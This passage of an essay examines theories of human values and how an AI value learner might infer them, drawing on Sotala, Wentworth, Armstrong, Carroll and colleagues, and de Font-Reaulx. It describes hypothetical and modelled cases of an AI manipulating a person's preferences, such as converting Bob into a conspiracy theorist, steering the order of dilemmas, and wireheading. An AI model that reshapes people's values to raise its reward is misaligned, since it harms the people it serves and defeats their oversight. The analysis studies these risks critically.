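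These theories have to separate good reasons for having an attitude from reasons that show something about its object. If a rich uncle offers the girl £100 to admire him, she has a reason to admire him, but the offer doesn't make him admirable. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. Her parents' praise for caring about fairness is similar. The praise may have made caring worthwhile for her, but unlike the fact that her colleague did better work than the manager's nephew, it has no bearing on whether fairness deserves her concern. This distinction explains better than Moore's argument why reward history seems irrelevant when someone asks what to value. Defenders of these theories have not agreed on a general way to tell the two kinds of reason apart, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this their central outstanding problem.

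W. D. Ross raised another objection in 1939. He argued that to admire something is partly to think it good, so defining "good" as "what it is fitting to admire" is circular. A. C. Ewing answered that admiration is an emotion, but Ross had already granted that it was partly an emotion, and his objection concerned the thought that comes with it. Sotala's affect would avoid the objection, because a plain pleasant feeling need not include any thought about goodness. A fitting-attitude theorist could therefore accept Sotala's description of what people value and add that they value the right things when their affect is fitting. The theorist would still have to explain what makes a pleasant feeling fitting.

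What is fitting can still depend on human nature. The encyclopedia gives the example of imaginary wolves that are rational but live alone. They would have no use for friendship and no reason to desire it. A theory like this ties friendship's value to the needs and feelings that humans share, rather than to the praise a person received in childhood.

### Reward as evidence

People often talk as if they discover what they value. Someone trains as a lawyer, finds the work dull, and says she only thought she wanted it. Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, suggest that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about a person's values and learns about those values much as it learns about anything else. De Font-Reaulx expresses a related idea by comparing reward to a thermometer reading.

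One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a man who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. He then hears that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. Next he hears that they are healthy, which raises his opinion of them without any reward, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgusted eating any insect, so his disgust is weak evidence of whether these ones are worth eating.

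The last step is a standard pattern in reasoning about causes, known as explaining away. Suppose the man starts with a 20% probability that eating larvae goes against his values and a 50% probability that he has an inborn aversion to insects. Either one would be certain to cause disgust, and nothing else would. When he feels disgusted, the probability that his values are responsible rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

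If he then becomes certain that he has the aversion, he would have felt disgusted anyway, and the probability goes back to 20%.

This helps with the two men whose cases look the same on Sotala's account. The drug's chemistry explains the addict's rush, so the rush is poor evidence that he values the drug. Years of hearing that his attraction is wrong explain the gay man's shame, so the shame is poor evidence that he values being different from how he is. The woman can examine her pleasure at a fair decision in the same way. It might come from an old wish to please her mother, but that is less likely if she feels the same pleasure about decisions her mother would have disliked.

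Rewards can be evidence of a person's values only if those values exist, and nobody can inspect values directly. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to Harry Potter, who doesn't exist but whom readers can still be wrong about, because many words and pictures are easiest to predict by assuming they depict one boy. Values are real in the same sense if a person's reward signals are easiest to summarise as the products of one consistent set of values. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is an empirical claim that people's rewards fit this pattern, and that it may turn out to be false.

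The comparison helps distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about those values. If having a child changes what a woman finds rewarding, and the change lasts for years, her values have changed. If she has always thought she wanted power but finds she is too squeamish to trample on anyone to get it, she may have learned something about values she had all along.

Readers raised two good objections. The first concerns a child who comes to feel good about dutiful work because the child's peers have a puritan work ethic. With different parents, the same child might have come to love solving puzzles. Upbringing has trained the reward signals themselves, so examining them more carefully won't reveal what the child would have valued without it. The second objection concerns drugs. Wentworth and Lorell liken a drug rush to half a television screen turning blue, which a viewer would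 blame on the television, not the programme. But some users say the drug is wonderful and they want more. The objector suspects that people dismiss the rush as interference only if they already dislike the idea of themselves pursuing the drug. If so, people must settle Frankfurt's question about which desires a person endorses before they can decide which rewards count as evidence.

The proposal is also closer to Sotala's than the word "evidence" suggests. If a person's values are whatever best summarises her reward signals, those signals still help to define her values. The main difference is that a summary can dismiss some rewards as noise, and Sotala's definition has no way to do that.

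### Having a value and being right to have it

Wentworth returned to the subject in his January 2025 essay *What Is the Alignment Problem?*, where he denies that a person's values are her stated preferences, her choices or her dopamine levels. He adds that some goals make sense only if the world contains the right pattern. A farmer can want his new hen to be third in the pecking order, but if the hens peck one another in a circle, there is no third place. Likewise, talk of a person's values makes sense only if her mind contains a suitable pattern.

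In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, published that November, he says people can find their values by imagining things and noticing how much they yearn for them. He thinks people use the word "goodness" for a collection of messages about what others should value, such as not stealing, sharing toys and respecting one's elders. He advises readers not to discard these messages carelessly, because many of them help people live together.

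On Wentworth's view, the origin of a person's value doesn't make it any less their own. A reader asked him about a 12-year-old girl who passionately wants to dress like the older teenagers she admires. Wentworth answered that if the style itself excites her, it is one of her values, wherever she got it from. If she only wants the teenagers to like her, then she values being liked. Another reader said that he values helping sick friends but finds the thought of shopping for one merely annoying. This is a problem for a test based on yearning, but not for Watson's, since the reader would calmly name such help as part of a good life.

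The hardest case in the discussion is a sadist who loves torturing animals and whose parents taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist has practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. He also accepted that if nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, they should torture them by the standard of their own values. This is consistent, but many people will see it as a reason to reject the standard. His account of goodness doesn't provide a better standard, because Moore's question applies to it too. An abolitionist in a slave-owning society could know exactly which messages people were spreading about slavery and still ask whether those messages were right.

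*Don't use the phrase "human values"* recommends that writers say "moral goodness" or "preferences" instead, depending on which they mean. Wentworth replied later in November that he needs a term for something that is not moral goodness, preferences, a goal, or a feeling. He called "human values" a placeholder for something he cannot yet define, and conceded that another researcher had given fairly compelling arguments that his attempts to describe it were not quite right.

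## What would a machine learning human values do with the definition?

A placeholder definition is enough for an essay about human values, but a machine meant to act on them needs a more precise one. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that an agent built on reinforcement learning will often work against people, because it pursues expected reward and they want other things. He instead proposed "value learners", which learn their utility function from evidence, but their designers have to specify what counts as evidence.

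The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone who may be at work or at home. The drone has a probability for each possible utility function U and a rule for updating these probabilities. It scores an action a by considering every history h that might follow:

score(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

The first sum runs over histories and the second over utility functions. Suppose the person is at work with a probability of 0.6, a sandwich in the right place is worth 1, and phoning first subtracts 0.1. Flying straight to the office scores 0.6, while phoning and then flying to the right place scores 0.9. Phoning scores higher only because the drone evaluates each future using the probabilities it would have in that future. If it kept its present 60–40 probabilities, the office would still score higher after the person had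 said "I'm at home", so phoning would only lower the total by 0.1.

According to the same post, judging actions by a future utility function need not encourage the drone to wirehead, because the designers' rule already fixes which observations may change that function, so the drone can't improve its score just by tampering with its memory. The approach therefore depends on the rule, which is easy to write for sandwiches. Writing one for human values requires some idea of what they are, and Sotala complained that nobody working on value learning had offered a satisfactory definition.

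### Sotala's procedure

He suggests that a value learner could use his definition as follows:

1. It finds out what rewards a particular person. Sotala thinks an AI could do much of this work itself, given a suitable definition of a source of reward.
2. It maps the person's concepts and the affect attached to each.
3. It ranks outcomes from this map, imitating the way the brain compares how appealing they are.
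4. If it is unsure about a scenario, it simulates how much reward the person would receive from living in it, and uses this to predict what value they would come to place on it.
5. If the person's values conflict, it models their moral reasoning to predict which side would end up feeling right.

Suppose the woman's employer considers letting a program decide promotions. Her map shows strong positive feelings about fairness and a mild dislike of being judged by a machine, but none about promotion by software, which she has never considered. The value learner therefore simulates five years under the new system. It might find that she has fewer quarrels with her manager and comes to approve of the system. The fourth step lets the procedure handle new questions, such as who owns the air once there are aeroplanes.

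The first step needs a definition of reward, which Sotala leaves open. Even a complete list of a person's past rewards would not show whether she values fairness or approval. The second step is not yet possible because no existing instrument can measure the affect attached to all of a person's concepts.

### Changing the person instead of the world

The fourth step has a more serious problem, which even a perfect simulation would not fix. Suppose the value learner compares two futures for the woman. In one, her firm promotes people on merit, and she rates her life there at 7. In the other, the manager keeps promoting relatives, but the value learner arranges for her to spend a lot of time with his family. She grows fond of them, comes to care more about loyalty than fairness, and rates her life at 9. If the value learner scores each future by the values she would have in it, it will choose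 the second, even though she would be appalled by it now.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) is an early formal treatment of agents that manipulate the process by which they learn values. It shows when some types of agent would do this and describes an "indifferent" agent that would not.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled the problem by letting the human's reward function change, partly in response to what the AI does. In their main example, a man named Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him some or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who wants to see more. The first showing is worth −100 to Bob as he is then, and each later one is worth +100 to the man he has become. If doing nothing is worth 10 per step to the original Bob, the totals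 over H steps are

always show: −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

never show: 10 × H

Leaving Bob alone gives the higher total over two steps (20 against 0), but converting him gives the higher total over three (100 against 30), and the gap keeps growing with more steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly optimise for this kind of total, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

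### Asking present values for permission

Sotala anticipated that a machine might rewrite people's minds to make them easier to reward. To prevent this, he proposes judging the machine's own actions by the same standard as other outcomes. Before changing someone, the machine must check whether that person would approve of the change, given their values. If they wouldn't, it is not allowed to make the change. This protects Bob, and it protects the woman from the plan involving her manager's family.

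The safeguard works only if the machine uses people's current values. But for unfamiliar scenarios, such as having one's brain rewritten, the procedure predicts what value the person would come to place on them. If the rewriting made the person approve of it, the procedure would predict approval. Sotala therefore needs to exempt questions of permission from his fourth step, and he doesn't mention doing so.

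Consulting present values has drawbacks too. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine arrives, a machine that follows his present values will show him more conspiracy theories and try to bring him back if he starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Sotala also wants to avoid lock-in, and could have the machine consult Bob again as his values change. That would help if Bob lost interest on his own, but he will keep asking for conspiracy theories as long as the machine keeps showing them to him.

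Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Given his present values, Derek would approve of the encouragement, so Sotala's safeguard allows it. The safeguard could therefore leave him permanently unhappy for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

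The hardest case for any general rule is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Carroll and colleagues gave her case exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but a rule that looks only at the rewards has to treat them alike:

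| Rule for judging what the AI does | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| By the values the person has at each moment | Convert him | Nudge her |
| By the values the person has at the start | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| By the values the person has at the end | Convert him | Nudge her |
| Act only if every possible version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

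They compared eight such rules and concluded that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

Sotala has an advantage here because his map contains more than the rewards. Diana may feel good about being a person who exercises even while she resents the nudge, whereas Bob may feel only distaste for becoming a conspiracy theorist. The machine could then tell the two cases apart. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about how one's own preferences change, and suggest that adding them might help. *Constructive Alignment* gives such "meta-preferences" a role similar to Sotala's safeguard. They restrict the system's actions by limiting how far it may shift someone's preferences or beliefs and shape what they come to care about. But when Diana is tired, her two feelings conflict, and someone still has to decide which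 one counts as permission.

### Nudges and the order of dilemmas

Sotala would allow the machine some influence over a person's values. He thinks a person's moral reasoning could lead to several different sets of values, none of them uniquely correct. If so, he suggests, the machine might nudge the person towards whichever set would be easiest to satisfy, as long as their present values endorse that nudging. Someone who values independence, or who wants to find an objective morality, could refuse.

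Critics fear that these machines will make people easier to satisfy, and consent is the only safeguard against this. It is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the machine can ask again after each change. Over a long series of small changes, a person could approve each one using the values the previous one gave her, and end up with values she would have rejected at the start.

The machine could also steer people without altering any feeling directly, by choosing which dilemmas they think about first. Suppose the woman's intuitions about fairness, loyalty and honesty have strengths of 6, 5 and 4, and an intuition that loses a dilemma falls to half its strength. She faces two dilemmas:

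- **The promotion:** fairness tells her to object, and loyalty to her manager tells her to keep quiet.
- **The expenses:** honesty tells her to report a friend's false claims, and loyalty tells her to keep quiet.

If she starts with the promotion, fairness wins and loyalty drops to 2.5. Honesty then beats loyalty, and she reports her friend. If she starts with the expenses, loyalty wins by 5 to 4 and she says nothing. Sotala hopes that value learners would help people grow morally by drawing their attention to scenarios they had overlooked. But any machine that does this must present the scenarios in some order, and that order may determine whether she reports her friend.

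When a person's answers to moral dilemmas change, an AI learning her values has to decide whether to follow the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes changes that reflect better-formed preferences, which an AI should follow, from random variation, which it should filter out. The two call for different methods, and telling them apart requires knowing why the person's answers changed. Sotala's model of moral reasoning is meant to provide that kind of explanation, but it doesn't determine the right order in which to present the dilemmas.

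He extends the idea of nudging to whole societies. If AI systems could find values that most people could agree on, they might coordinate to direct the world's population towards them, and he thinks one could be very optimistic about this because cultures can change so much. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the concern that widely used assistants will instead slow moral change by anchoring people to their past values. Either outcome would give the designers of these systems great influence over everyone else's values. Individual consent is a poor safeguard because people who don't consent still absorb values from neighbours who do.

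### Inferring values from other values

A machine may be able to handle new cases without simulating a changed person. De Font-Reaulx (2023), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from how easily people predict each other's values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy. Statistical methods can predict which songs someone will like, but they have no precedents for outcomes that have never occurred.

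In his formula, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact is the expected value of x if o happens minus its expected value if o doesn't happen, using the person's own beliefs about the probabilities. His example is a woman named Miriam who may get a flu vaccine. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it 0, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. Then

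Impact = (0.05 × −100) − (0.15 × −100) = 10

If a sore arm makes vaccination itself worth −2, its total value to her is 8. That total would fall to −2 if she learned that she was already immune. A machine using the formula could then predict that she would stop wanting the vaccine, which a machine that had inferred only a reward for being vaccinated could not do.

This approach suits the dispute about airspace better than Sotala's does, because the judges also asked what purpose owning the air served. It also gives the machine less reason to change what people ultimately care about, since the machine reasons from their existing ends. But the formula also depends on people's beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because he falsely believes it is harmless, and leaves the question open. A machine that simply maximised V might favour leaving his false belief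 in place, whereas Sotala's simulation would at least include the lung disease caused by smoking.

The formula also explains little about ends. It includes the intrinsic value of fairness, but not how the woman acquired that value or when she might lose it. Like explanations that use only beliefs and desires, it leaves out what she counts as unfair. The two approaches therefore seem complementary. A machine would need something like Sotala's map to find a person's ends and the concepts that define them, and could then use means-end reasoning to work out much of the rest.

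### Tests of the two approaches

No published experiment appears to have tested Sotala's procedure or de Font-Reaulx's inference from one value to another. *Machine Theory of Mind* cites neuroscience showing that people compute expected value, but this doesn't show that a machine could reconstruct someone's values from a few known ones. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that a detailed statistical model can recover people's social motives from their choices, with reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. Such a model would help a machine find the first few values, but it infers them from behaviour rather than from other values.

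The closest test, *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), measured whether language models learn the value behind a person's choices. It showed nine models 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In one set, the user always preferred an AI that avoided harm and used formal language to one that promoted justice and used informal language. The models then predicted the user's choice when the styles were swapped, so that the AI that avoided harm was informal and the one that promoted justice was formal. On average they followed the value in 30% of cases and the style in the rest. Every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling them to generalise from the value helped somewhat, but they still scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

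The choices fitted both readings equally well, so the models' answers came from an assumption rather than a misreading of the evidence. Most people would find that assumption odd, since few users care more about an assistant's tone than about whether it harms anyone. Models released since then may do better. Ashkinaze and colleagues also gave the models only choices, whereas Sotala's learner would have information about how the user felt about harm and formality, and de Font-Reaulx's would have information about what the user thought each was good for.
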